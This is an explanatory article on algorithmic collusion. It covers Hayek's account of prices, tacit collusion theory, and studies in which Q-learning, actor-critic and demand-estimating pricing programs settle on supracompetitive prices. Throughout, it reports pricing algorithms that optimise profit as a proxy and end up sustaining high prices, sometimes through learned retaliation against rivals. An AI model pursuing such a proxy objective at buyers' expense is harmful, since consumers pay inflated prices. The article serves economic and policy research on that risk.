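# Algorithmic collusion and the use of prices and profit as targets for AI

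## How do prices guide decisions, and what is collusion?

Algorithmic collusion occurs when competing sellers let software set their prices and the software settles on higher prices than competition would produce, although nobody told it to coordinate. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. In the paper's own simulation, simple programs rewarded only for profit learned to charge high prices by trial and error.

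Those programs are optimisers, systems that search for actions that score well on a stated objective. Profit seems a reasonable objective for a seller, since in a competitive market a firm earns it mostly by supplying what people want at a price they will pay. How far we can trust that reasoning depends on what prices do in an economy and who can move them.

### Prices as carriers of knowledge

The classic account of what prices do is *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945). Hayek objected to treating the economy as a problem of computing the best allocation from a list of everyone's preferences and resources, because nobody has that list. The relevant knowledge is local and scattered among many people, who know, for example, that a machine stands idle or that a surplus stock could cover an interruption in supply. Another of his examples is the shipper who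 makes a living by filling the half-empty journeys of tramp steamers. Sending all this knowledge to a central office as statistics does not help much, because statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision.

Hayek wanted decisions left to the person on the spot. That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, but Hayek argued that very little is enough, provided there is a price.

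Hayek used tin to show how prices guide decisions. If a new use for tin turns up somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin see the higher price and use less, without needing to know which event occurred or where. The few people who know about the new use direct tin towards it, others fill the resulting gap from other sources, and the adjustment spreads to tin's substitutes, their substitutes and everything made of tin. Hayek compared the people in this chain to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

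In *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, Bowles describes a price in this account as both a message and a motivation. When the price of tin rises, a manufacturer learns that tin is scarcer and would lose money by ignoring the change. The price signal (the information a price gives buyers and sellers about cost, scarcity and value) therefore guides decisions through people's wish for profit.

Hayek said the price mechanism works less well as prices grow more rigid, and he mentioned monopoly only in passing, as a halfway house between central planning and competition. But monopoly matters for the tin example. If a handful of mine owners agree to hold back supply, the price rises and users economise as they would in a real shortage, even though there is as much tin in the ground as ever. The users cannot tell the two cases apart. The great advantage of Hayek's mechanism is that users do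 not need to know why the price rose, but this also leaves them exposed when the cause is a seller's decision.

### What the first welfare theorem assumes

The first welfare theorem gives conditions under which market prices lead to a good outcome. According to the theorem, a competitive market in equilibrium (where supply matches demand for every good at the going prices) reaches a Pareto-efficient allocation of goods, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. This rules out waste but not unfairness, since an economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto-efficient.

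Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list the conditions: there are no externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people outside the trade), trading itself costs nothing, everyone has full information, and competition is perfect. Perfect competition is the condition that matters here, because it requires everyone to be a price-taker, a buyer or seller too small to change the market price. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes describes this as nobody withholding goods to push the price up, and calls the assumption realistic in an economy with many agents.

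The pursuit of profit leads a seller who takes the price as given to make every worthwhile trade, but it can lead a seller large enough to move the price to leave some of them unmade. If wheat sells at 10 a sack and one more sack costs 9 to grow, a farmer who takes the price as given grows it and earns 1. A large seller who sells 100 sacks at 10 might have to drop the price on all of them to 9.95 to sell one more. Its revenue would rise by only 4.95, from 1,000 to 1,004.95, which doesn't cover the 9 it costs to grow the extra sack. The large seller therefore stops at 100, and a buyer who would have paid 9.95 goes without.

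Undercutting can keep prices low even in a market with very few sellers. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition directorate, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) start with two firms that make an identical product at the same unit cost. If either firm charges more than cost, the other can charge slightly less and take every customer, so competition drives the price down to cost. A firm can then earn more only by producing more cheaply or offering something better, and buyers tend to gain from either. Without the threat of undercutting, a firm can increase its profit more easily by raising its price, even if it is no greedier than before.

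### Cartels, tacit collusion and prices that are merely high

Sellers can remove the threat by talking to each other. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes two widget merchants who meet in a tavern to discuss raising their prices together, then drop the idea because it is illegal. If they had gone ahead, they would have formed an explicit cartel, a group of competitors who communicate and agree to limit competition. For well over a century, US law has banned such deals and relied on competition to keep prices fair.

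Tacit collusion gets sellers to a similar place with no deal to ban. It needs only that they meet repeatedly and care about the future. In the two-firm example from Ivaldi and colleagues, let the firms charge some price above cost and split a joint profit of π per period. Let each also expect that any undercutting will end the arrangement for good and return the price to cost. Write δ for the discount factor, the weight a firm puts on next period's money relative to today's. A firm that sticks to the high price earns π/2 in every period, worth (π/2)/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that undercuts takes the whole π once and nothing afterwards. Sticking pays if

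(π/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

With n firms the threshold becomes 1 − 1/n. Three firms need a discount factor of about 0.67 and ten need 0.9, which is one reason economists worry most about markets with few sellers.

Economists call this kind of pattern, in which rivals answer a price cut with cuts that make it unprofitable, a reward-punishment scheme. Ivaldi and colleagues note that it works only if the loss from retaliation is large enough to deter a price cut and the other firms find it in their interest to retaliate once one has happened. The theory is less helpful for predicting whether a given industry will collude, because it identifies which outcomes could be sustained but not which of them will occur.

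The law has traditionally tolerated tacit collusion, in which companies simply watch and match each other. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that the assumptions behind this tolerance do not hold for algorithms and that antitrust law can apply to them. Many other scholars see a gap in liability because there is no agreement between competitors.

Prices can also be high without collusion of either kind. When a market has few sellers, or when buyers prefer particular products, each firm acting on its own may do best by charging well above cost. Sellers may also set high prices by mistake. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which learning programs held back output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory of past play than when they had one. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for past behaviour,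 so its high prices look like a failure to learn. For this reason, Calvano and colleagues do not call a price collusive just because it is high.

### The two-seller test market

To measure any of this, researchers need a market whose competitive and monopoly prices they already know. Calvano and colleagues built one that several later studies have reused. Two sellers each offer a product with a unit cost of 1 and set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Buyers regard the products as similar but not identical, so a seller who cuts its price gains some of the rival's customers and not all of them. Some buyers take neither product. Economists call this smooth form of demand logit. With the standard settings, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, also use, the quantity that seller 1 sells at prices p₁ and p₂ is

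q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 2 stands for the quality of the product and the 1 in the denominator for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 governs how readily buyers switch: the smaller it is, the closer the two products come to being perfect substitutes.

Two prices serve as landmarks. The Nash price, about 1.473, is the price at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone in a single round. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximises the two sellers' joint profit. Anything above the Nash price counts as supracompetitive. The formula gives these profits per round:

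| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

The last row shows the gain from undercutting. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, either can cut its price to about 1.66 and raise its profit for that round from 0.337 to 0.412, at the rival's expense. If the rival responds by charging the Nash price forever, the cut is profitable only for a seller that discounts the future heavily, with a discount factor below about 0.4 according to Calvano and colleagues. The standard experiment uses 0.95, so sellers who understand the game could easily sustain collusion, but this doesn't establish whether a learning program would find it.

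The collusion index places an observed price between the landmarks:

collusion index = (observed price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

This measure equals 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. In the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the rival's price averaged 1.775 before any disturbance. That is 0.302 above the Nash price, and the monopoly price is 0.452 above it, so the measure is 0.302/0.452, or about 0.67.

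Calvano and colleagues apply the same index to profits, which gives different values. If both sellers charge 1.775, each earns about 0.322 per round, which is 0.87 on the profit scale but 0.67 on the price scale, because profit barely changes as the price nears the monopoly level. A profit index of 0.85 in one study and a price index of 0.67 in another may therefore describe nearly the same behaviour. Zero on the scale is the Nash price, which is still 47% above unit cost because each seller has customers who prefer its product. The price-takers in the welfare theorem would sell at cost. A high index also does not show whether threats of retaliation, mistakes or something else keep the price up.

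### The learner, the measure and the signal

The sellers in this market are usually Q-learning programs, which Calvano and colleagues chose partly because a few parameters describe them completely. Q-learning keeps a table with one row for each situation and one column for each action. In the standard set-up, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round and the action is one of 15 possible prices, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run payoff from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates only the cell it has just used. It keeps most of the old estimate (85% at a common setting) and mixes in a new one, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best cell in the next situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by picking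 at random, more often at first than later. Mathematicians have shown that, under certain conditions, this procedure converges on the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment. The guarantee does not hold when the rival is also learning, because the environment then keeps changing.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people make it a target. Profit is a proxy for how well a firm serves its buyers, so a program that optimises profit may raise it without serving them better.

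Collusion can stop a price from informing buyers about how scarce a good is. A workshop that buys a component at 1.775, when competition would have brought the price to 1.473, economises on the component as though it were scarcer than it is, as tin users do when mine owners form a cartel.

The other concerns the data the algorithm learns from. Calvano and colleagues mention work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) on pricing systems that ignore competitors when they estimate demand. If two such sellers happen to raise their prices together, each loses fewer customers than if it had raised its price alone. A seller whose model leaves out the rival's price then concludes that buyers care little about price, and charges more. The algorithm is no longer learning accurately from market data. Unlike sellers who know demand exactly and collude on purpose, a seller with a faulty model misleads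 itself before it misleads its buyers.

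## How do pricing algorithms learn to charge high prices?

Each program in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues starts with only a table of payoff estimates and no model of demand. The economists concluded that two such programs could learn to collude in the strict sense, where prices stay high because undercutting would be unprofitable. Other researchers have since reproduced the high prices, but they still disagree about what keeps the prices up. Two papers from October 2026 give nearly opposite answers.

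### Training the two sellers

The 15 available prices run in equal steps of about 0.04 from 1.43, just below the Nash price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. If s is the table row for the previous round's prices, a the price charged, π the profit and s′ the row for the next round, a program updates its estimate Q as follows:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in row s′]

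In their main experiment, Calvano and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.15 and the discount factor δ to 0.95. The probability of exploring in round t was e^(−βt), with β = 0.000004. Every price was random at the start, about two in three were after 100,000 rounds, and fewer than one in fifty were after a million. Over a session, a program visited each cell about 20 times on average through random exploration alone.

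The formula shows how a program with no concept of a rival can end up rejecting an immediate gain. Suppose both sellers charge 1.775, so that each earns 0.322 a round, worth 6.44 in discounted profit. A cut to 1.61 would earn 0.353 for one round. But the estimate for the cut also includes the value of the row it leads to, and if the best estimate in that row is below about 6.41, only half a percent less than 6.44, the cut scores worse than keeping the price at 1.775. If the rival usually lowers its price after a cut, the estimate will fall by more than that, and the program will stop undercutting. The program would behave the same way if the estimate were too low for another reason, such as bad luck in the few rounds when it tried the cut. Much of the later dispute is about how to tell these two cases apart.

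Calvano and colleagues ended a session once the top-scoring price in every row of both tables had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions met this condition. The average time ranged from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on how much the programs explored, and was 850,000 with mid-range settings. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, with 1,000 sessions for each, the average profit index lay between 0.70 and 0.90. It was 0.85 in the main experiment, and fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In the main experiment, the two sellers settled on a single shared price in only 28% of sessions, and their prices cycled in about 36%.

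The economists also ran versions in which threats could not work. When they cut the discount factor to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future losses, the profit index dropped to 0.16. Even 0.16 overstates the collusion, since sellers who rounded the Nash price up to the next available price would score 0.12. Programs without memory also priced close to the Nash level.

Pricing algorithms can learn to charge high prices even when they don't set them simultaneously. Klein (2021) had Q-learning programs take turns, each choosing its price while its rival's stayed fixed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Klein found prices above the competitive level, and that how high they were depended on how finely the experimenter divided the price range.

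### What happened after a forced price cut

To find out why the sellers did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues made one trained program cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The rival, still following its own table, cut its price in the next round. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first earned less discounted profit than if it had left its price alone.

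They repeated the exercise with every possible price cut. For pairs that had settled at 1.78, their percentages translate into roughly these prices:

| Forced price | Rival's price in the next round | Forced seller's own price in the next round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.55 |

The last row was important to their argument because after a cut of only 0.04, both sellers dropped their prices far below the price set by that cut. A price war would produce this further drop, but there would be no obvious reason for it if prices were just returning to a stable level. The seller that made the cut also lowered its price as soon as its table was again used to set it, although the rival's last price had still been high. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the table already reflected the coming punishment. They also found that profits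 tended to be higher in settings where the rival made harsher price cuts, with a correlation of 0.76.

This is why the researchers interpret the pattern as a reward-punishment scheme. Under the textbook threat in the previous section, one act of undercutting ends high prices for good. The researchers never saw a program learn that rule, which they attributed to random exploration. Both programs explore at random for hundreds of thousands of rounds, so one would soon have undercut by accident and started a permanent price war. Instead, the programs learned to resume high prices. In 92% of sessions, the pair returned to its usual prices from every one of the 225 possible starting points.

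In simpler markets, the algorithms learn rules that a person can read. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners adopted a strategy called win-stay lose-shift, which repeats an action that went well and changes one that went badly. In a market with one high and one low price, if one seller cuts from the high price, it does well and stays at the low price, while its rival does badly and switches to the low price. Both then do badly, so after one round of price war they both return to the high price. The program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) likewise learned to respond to a deviation with a single round at the Nash price. Calvano and colleagues found no such readable rule in their 15-price tables. Apart from the spike at the usual prices, the tables had no recognisable shape, and they differed from one session to the next.

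### Price wars that nobody provoked

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that when one seller raises its price, an aggressive price war follows, just as it does after a cut. A human cartel member would have little reason to retaliate against a price rise, since a competitor's higher price sends it extra customers. Epivent and Lambin also found pairs of sellers that settled on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and then punished departures from them, which is hard to reconcile with a cartel.

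They accepted that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, and their opponents made the same point in reply. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, noted that under the textbook permanent threat, a seller is also punished for charging too much, because any departure from the agreed price triggers the punishment. They still called the result puzzling for programs that learn by trial and error. So the price-rise finding does not refute the punishment reading, but it makes the comparison with a human cartel less natural.

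den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, attacked the inference itself. They cut the market down to two prices, which makes it possible to check every pair of strategies, and showed that strategies with no collusive logic can generate the same drop and return. In their simulations, a substantial share of the high prices did not rest on a collusive equilibrium. Convergence to the collusive equilibria that did exist was very slow and often failed. Their method does not carry over to the original market, because a table with 225 rows and 15 prices allows 15^225 strategies, a number with 265 digits. But if the pattern can arise without a punishment strategy in a small market, seeing it in a large one does not prove that the programs have learned to punish.

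### The 2026 audit

To test the trained programs directly, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs for two million rounds each, then switched off learning and exploration so that every table stayed fixed. The average price index was 0.668. Forcing one program to cut its price reproduced the published result. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier levels in 98% of pairs.

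One test repeated the price rise. They forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, and in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival responded by cutting its own price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51. This rules out a strategy of reacting specifically to undercutting, but they acknowledge that the rival could be reacting to any departure from the usual prices.

They next asked whether the return to high prices is evidence of a punishment rule. With both tables fixed, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, and there are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually enter a loop. For 914 of the trained pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points led to the same loop, so prices would return to it after any disturbance. Training did have some effect. Pairs of randomly filled tables returned after only 70% of disturbances and took about 14 rounds, while trained pairs returned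 after 99% and took 5. Still, the return isn't evidence of a punishment rule if it would follow any disturbance. It isn't evidence against one either, since two sellers using a punishment rule such as win-stay lose-shift also return to high prices from every starting point.

Another test paired each program with a scripted seller that charges a high price until someone undercuts it and then charges the Nash price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it, and they never got back to high prices. A program that understood threats in general would not have undercut the seller. The economists also compared each program's responses with those that would maximise its current profit and found only a weak match, with an average correlation of 0.18. This is weaker evidence, because a seller that punishes also has to give up some current profit. Finally, they wrote two punishment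 rules by hand and fitted both into the same 225-row table, which shows that the table is large enough to hold one.

In the clearest result, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, even when the two programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. So no program had learned a collusive strategy that worked with partners other than the one it had trained with. This result alone is weak evidence about whether threats operate within the original pair, because those two sellers might well punish each other in a way that doesn't work with a new partner.

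Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether a seller could profit by deviating against its original rival. A one-round price cut gave the same result as in the 2020 paper. The seller gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But a seller that deviates doesn't have to return to its old table after one round. Because the rival's table was fixed, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the most profitable plan against it over all future rounds, including the rival's reactions. This plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already earning as much as they could against their rival, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

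A seller can lose money by cutting its price once but make money by following a longer plan. Suppose, as an invented example, that the rival's table has a flaw: after a round in which the seller charged 1.66 and the rival charged 1.85, the rival charges 1.85 again. A seller that steers the market to those prices and stays there earns about 0.38 a round, compared with 0.32 when both charge 1.775. It may have to go through a short price war first, but its later profits make up for the loss. A seller that cuts once and then returns to its old table goes through the price war without ever reaching those more profitable prices.

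Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expect flaws of this kind because of how exploration fades. Late in training, the programs spend nearly all their time around a few familiar prices, so most rows of the table get few updates and many stay close to their starting values. The profitable plan runs through those rows. On this account, prices stay high because neither program ever tries that plan, which would bring them down. If so, a finer price grid should weaken coordination, because it spreads the same exploration over more rows. They found that the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. A price index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.37, still well below the 0.70 that Calvano and colleagues reported with 100 prices. The audit's fixed limit of two million rounds may explain part of this gap, since Calvano and colleagues let their programs run until they settled.

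### The evidence that retaliation matters

The best evidence for the other side, that punishment sustains high prices, comes from markets in which threats are impossible. In 2023, Calvano and colleagues revisited the difference between genuine collusion, where punishment sustains the price, and spurious collusion, where sellers miss a chance to earn more. Their market had identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who would pay up to 2. With random exploration, programs without memory ended up at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory also priced competitively when they put little weight on the future, but earned more than 80% of monopoly profit when they put enough weight on it. High prices thus appeared only where retaliation could deter a seller.

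Starting estimates that are far too high could also produce spurious collusion. The program keeps trying new prices until each one has earned less than estimated, then explores little. Programs trained this way reached high prices even without memory, and forced price cuts did not trigger punishment.

This is evidence against the idea that retaliation plays no part in learning. The comparison is imperfect, though, because changing the discount factor also changes how quickly new information replaces old in the table. In their 2020 paper, Calvano and colleagues gave this as the likely reason that profits, oddly, rose slightly as the discount factor approached zero. Removing a program's memory also shrinks its table from 225 rows to one, which makes competing far easier to learn.

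In a second audit from October 2026, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) concluded that the Q-learners they tested punish price cuts. They ran two copies of the same market and forced a price cut in one of them. For each unit of the forced cut, the rival Q-learner cut its own price by 1.30 units, whereas a seller interested only in its current profit would have cut by 0.29 to 0.44 units. The response was therefore much larger than ordinary competition would produce, and the seller that had cut first lost money.

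Most of the conflict between the two audits comes from their different definitions. Tran and Yu call a response enforcement if it is stronger than ordinary competition and makes the deviation unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. A response that also follows price rises, or that works only with one partner, still qualifies. They also test deviations that last a single round. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that these are usually unprofitable, but their audit requires that no plan for deviating, of any length, be profitable. This stricter standard is the one normally used to define an equilibrium in repeated-game theory, and most of the trained pairs fail it.

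One disagreement may be factual. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their main sessions each program was playing a best response to the other, at least along the usual path of prices, and that the average loss from imperfect play on that path was 0.2%. They concluded that even a very clever opponent would find little to exploit. A gain of 17.5% conflicts with that conclusion, but both numbers can be right if, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think, the earlier calculation covered only a change to one price, after which the seller goes back to its table. The original description is ambiguous, because Calvano and colleagues mention best responses to the rival's final strategy, which suggests the full calculation, but also solving linear equations, which fits the narrower one. Different training explains only part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five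 pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%, though five pairs is a small sample.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the punishment explanation. Trained Q-learners respond to a simple undercut in a way that makes it unprofitable, and the 2023 experiments suggest that this affects how the high prices arise. The stronger claim, that the prices hold because no seller could earn more by deviating, looks wrong for most pairs of Q-learners.

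### How long the learning takes

If sellers changed their prices every hour, a million rounds of learning would take more than a century. Firms could avoid the wait by training programs in simulation, where a session takes a few seconds of computing time, according to Calvano and colleagues. But the programs would then face rivals they had not trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals and let them keep learning, the profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time, which would still be thousands of rounds at real prices.

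Newer algorithms learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaced the table with soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates the long-run payoff of any price and another uses those estimates to choose prices. If 1.70 turns out well, the estimates for 1.69 and 1.71 change too, whereas Q-learning would update a single cell. The method also explores less when one price is clearly better. In the same two-seller market, some runs reached high prices backed by punishment within about 50,000 rounds, which would still take about six years at one price change an hour.

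The results were also less reliable than with Q-learning. Over 100 runs, the profit index averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60, and sellers who picked prices at random would have scored 0.40. At the end of training, 36% of the forced one-round cuts were unprofitable. This doesn't mean that 36% of programs had learned to collude, because the share had been 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the Nash level. Near that level, a seller has almost nothing to gain from changing its price, so a tiny loss is about as likely as a tiny gain. The better evidence comes from the runs that had high prices and also passed the test. In those runs, the rival cut its price after a deviation, and both sellers then raised their prices again together. Frick found that 83% of the unprofitable cuts stayed unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five rounds, but he did not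 calculate the best possible plan against each rival, so the objection from the 2026 audit could apply here too.

Frick also mentions that proximal policy optimisation, another common training method, led to high prices much faster. It reached a profit index above 0.80 in around 5,000 rounds, or about seven months of hourly prices. The programs it produced charged high prices whatever the rival did, without punishing it.

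## Can algorithms be misled by the market data they create?

Programs much simpler than those trained by proximal policy optimisation can also charge high prices without threats. A firm can fit a line through its own past prices and sales, charge the price that looks most profitable on that line, add the result to its data and repeat. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) argue that many firms price roughly this way because Q-learning is slow and costly to train. The line leaves out rivals' prices, as do the pricing systems that Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt studied.

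### Demand estimates that ignore the rival

An invented market illustrates the problem. Two sellers have no costs, and in each round each of them sells

10 − 2 × own price + 1 × rival's price

If only one seller raises its price by 1, it loses 2 units of sales. If both raise their prices by 1, each loses only 1 unit. A seller that records only its own prices can't distinguish these cases, so its estimate of how its price affects its sales depends on how closely the two prices moved together. Let r be the correlation between the two prices in the data, and suppose both prices vary equally. When a seller's price was 1 above its average, the rival's was typically r above its own average, so a line fitted to the seller's sales against its price has a slope of −2 + r.

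The price stops moving once it looks optimal on the fitted line. With no costs, that happens when sales equal the price times the steepness of the line. If both sellers charge p, each sells 10 − p, so the resting price satisfies

10 − p = (2 − r) × p, which gives p = 10/(3 − r)

| Correlation r | Estimated slope | Resting price | Profit per round | Best price if the rival stays put | Profit at that price |
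| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 4.00 | 24.0 | 3.50 | 24.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 3.75 | 28.1 |

The top row is the Nash price and the bottom row is the monopoly price. In the middle row, the fitted line predicts that a cut from 4 to 3.50 would sell 6.75 units and earn 23.6, so the seller leaves its price at 4. The cut would actually sell 7 units and earn 24.5. Both sellers avoid the cut because they rely on faulty estimates, not because they fear a price war.

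The error can also push prices below the Nash price. If the prices tended to move in opposite directions, with r = −0.5, the sellers would settle at 2.86. Cooper and colleagues showed that sellers who ignore each other can end up below, at or above the Nash price. According to Baek and colleagues, the proof constructs a three-round history for each target price, after which prices stay at that target. This shows which prices can persist, but not which ones ordinary sellers would reach.

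### Where the correlation comes from

Sellers' prices can be correlated because the sellers use identical software. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied sellers that use an upper-confidence-bound rule, a rule with no randomness that favours prices that have earned well but adds a bonus for prices the seller has rarely tried. In a market without noise, according to Baek and colleagues, two such sellers have the same internal estimates after two rounds and set the same prices from the third. Each then gets data only on what happens when both prices are high or both are low, as in the bottom row of the table. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), the 2021 result holds when the noise in profits is small enough.

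*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) extends this to bandit algorithms, which keep a running score for each price and ignore rivals' past prices. Two identical sellers using a deterministic bandit algorithm always end up colluding, in the sense that they charge the same high price, but with a broad class of randomised bandit algorithms they never collude in the long run. This might suggest that a little independent randomness is enough to prevent collusion.

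The main theorem of Baek and colleagues shows that sellers who estimate demand can end up charging supracompetitive prices even if they experiment independently. In their model, each seller first tries random prices, then charges the price that looks best on its fitted demand line. A seller's best response is the price that would earn it the most given its rivals' average experimental prices. Final prices are supracompetitive if every seller's own average experimental price was above its best response, or if every seller's was below.

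In the invented market, a seller's best response is 2.50 plus a quarter of its rival's price. Sellers who experiment around 4 and 4.40 meet the condition because both prices are above their best responses, which are 3.60 and 3.50. Sellers who experiment around 3 and 4 don't meet it, because the first price is below its best response of 3.50 and the second is above its best response of 3.25.

Suppose both sellers experiment with prices around 2. Their experiments are independent, so r is zero, the first estimates are accurate, and both sellers move to the best response, 3, at the same time. Each sees its sales fall from about 8 to about 7, a loss of 1 unit instead of the 2 it would have lost by raising its price alone. These rounds flatten the fitted line and push the next price higher. Baek and colleagues prove that once every seller is charging more than its own past average, none of them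 can be the first to drop back below it, so the correlation never disappears from the data.

They also calculate where prices end up when all sellers first experiment around the same price, in the limit of very small experiments and a very long run afterwards. If that price is between the Nash and monopoly prices, the sellers stay there. If it is below the Nash price, they end up at the monopoly price, or at the highest price allowed if that is lower. In the invented market, sellers who experimented around 4 would stay at 4, while those who experimented around 2 would climb to 5. Low starting prices lead to the highest final prices because the climb creates the misleading data.

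The proof assumes linear demand, identical sellers, and long periods of experimenting and pricing. With two sellers, its condition covers at least a quarter of the possible pairs of experimental averages, whatever the demand. The paper's main simulated market is the invented one above, with prices a fifth as high. On the scale used here, sellers who experimented around 3.30, just under the Nash price, stayed near the Nash price in about a quarter of 2,500 runs and ended near the monopoly price in the rest.

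Baek and colleagues then simulated the Boston rental market, using a demand model from earlier research and 801 representative homes, each treated as a separate firm. Rents rose above the Nash level from most starting points, and most of the rise came within 50 rounds of pricing. The rise was smallest when firms had experimented close to the Nash rents. The simulation shows that the mechanism works with realistic demand, but it does not show that the mechanism has raised actual rents, because the economists set the firms' costs to make actual Boston rents the Nash benchmark.

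### Whether continued experiments restore competition

Sellers in that model experiment only at the start. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) let sellers keep experimenting by adding a random amount to every price. They find that prices converge to the Nash level if the random amounts don't shrink over time, because the independent variation outweighs the correlation between sellers' prices. The proof requires experiments that are large relative to the effect of rivals' prices, but prices in the simulations converged even when this condition failed by a factor of ten or more.

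If the experiments fade, prices can again settle at many different levels. Most simulated markets ended above the Nash price when both sellers' experiments faded at the same rate, but prices clustered around the Nash level when one seller's faded much more slowly. Wu and Zeevi conclude that these high prices are brittle, since firms are unlikely to match their experiments without coordinating.

They also ask whether a firm would choose to ignore its rivals' prices. A seller that includes those prices in its model learns the true demand and earns the Nash profit in the long run. A seller that ignores them earns slightly less because it has to keep experimenting, and each experiment moves it away from its best price. On this comparison, modelling rivals is the better choice whatever the other sellers do. Wu and Zeevi describe the high prices as "failures to learn".

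This comparison assumes that sellers who ignore their rivals will keep experimenting. Wu and Zeevi argue that they will because a seller who experiments much less than its rival is left with biased estimates, which gives each an incentive to experiment more. But sellers with biased estimates can still earn high profits. In the invented market, two sellers stuck at 4 each earn 24 a round, compared with 22.2 at the Nash price. A firm that knew the true demand could earn 24.5 for as long as its rival stayed at 4, but if the rival then learned too, both would be worse off than before. The paper makes a good case that a competent newcomer would disrupt these prices, but it is less convincing on whether firms that already benefit from them would pay for the experiments needed to correct their estimates.

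### Stale estimates in trial-and-error learners

Programs that never estimate a demand curve can make a related mistake. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, demonstrate it with a game in which two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are:

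| | Other player contributes | Other player keeps the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribute | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Keep the money | $3.80 | $2.00 |

Keeping the money always pays 20 cents more than contributing it, just as undercutting always pays in a single round of a pricing game. Banchio and Mantegazza gave this decision to Q-learning programs with no memory of past play, so each program kept only two estimates, one per action. The programs picked an action at random 10% of the time. When g was large, they contributed most of the time, in irregular cycles.

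The cycles arise because each program updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken. While both programs are contributing, the estimate for contributing reflects the $3.60 they each receive. An occasional experiment with keeping the money earns $3.80, so the estimate for keeping it rises until one program switches. The other soon follows, and both get $2. Since they are keeping the money in nearly every round, the estimate for keeping it falls quickly. The estimate for contributing hardly changes because they rarely try it, so it still reflects the rounds when both contributed. Contributing looks better again, and both return to it.

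In effect, each program compares contributing when the other contributes with keeping when the other keeps. The correct comparison holds the other player's action fixed. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the programs' errors spontaneous coupling. It arises without threats, even though the programs experiment independently.

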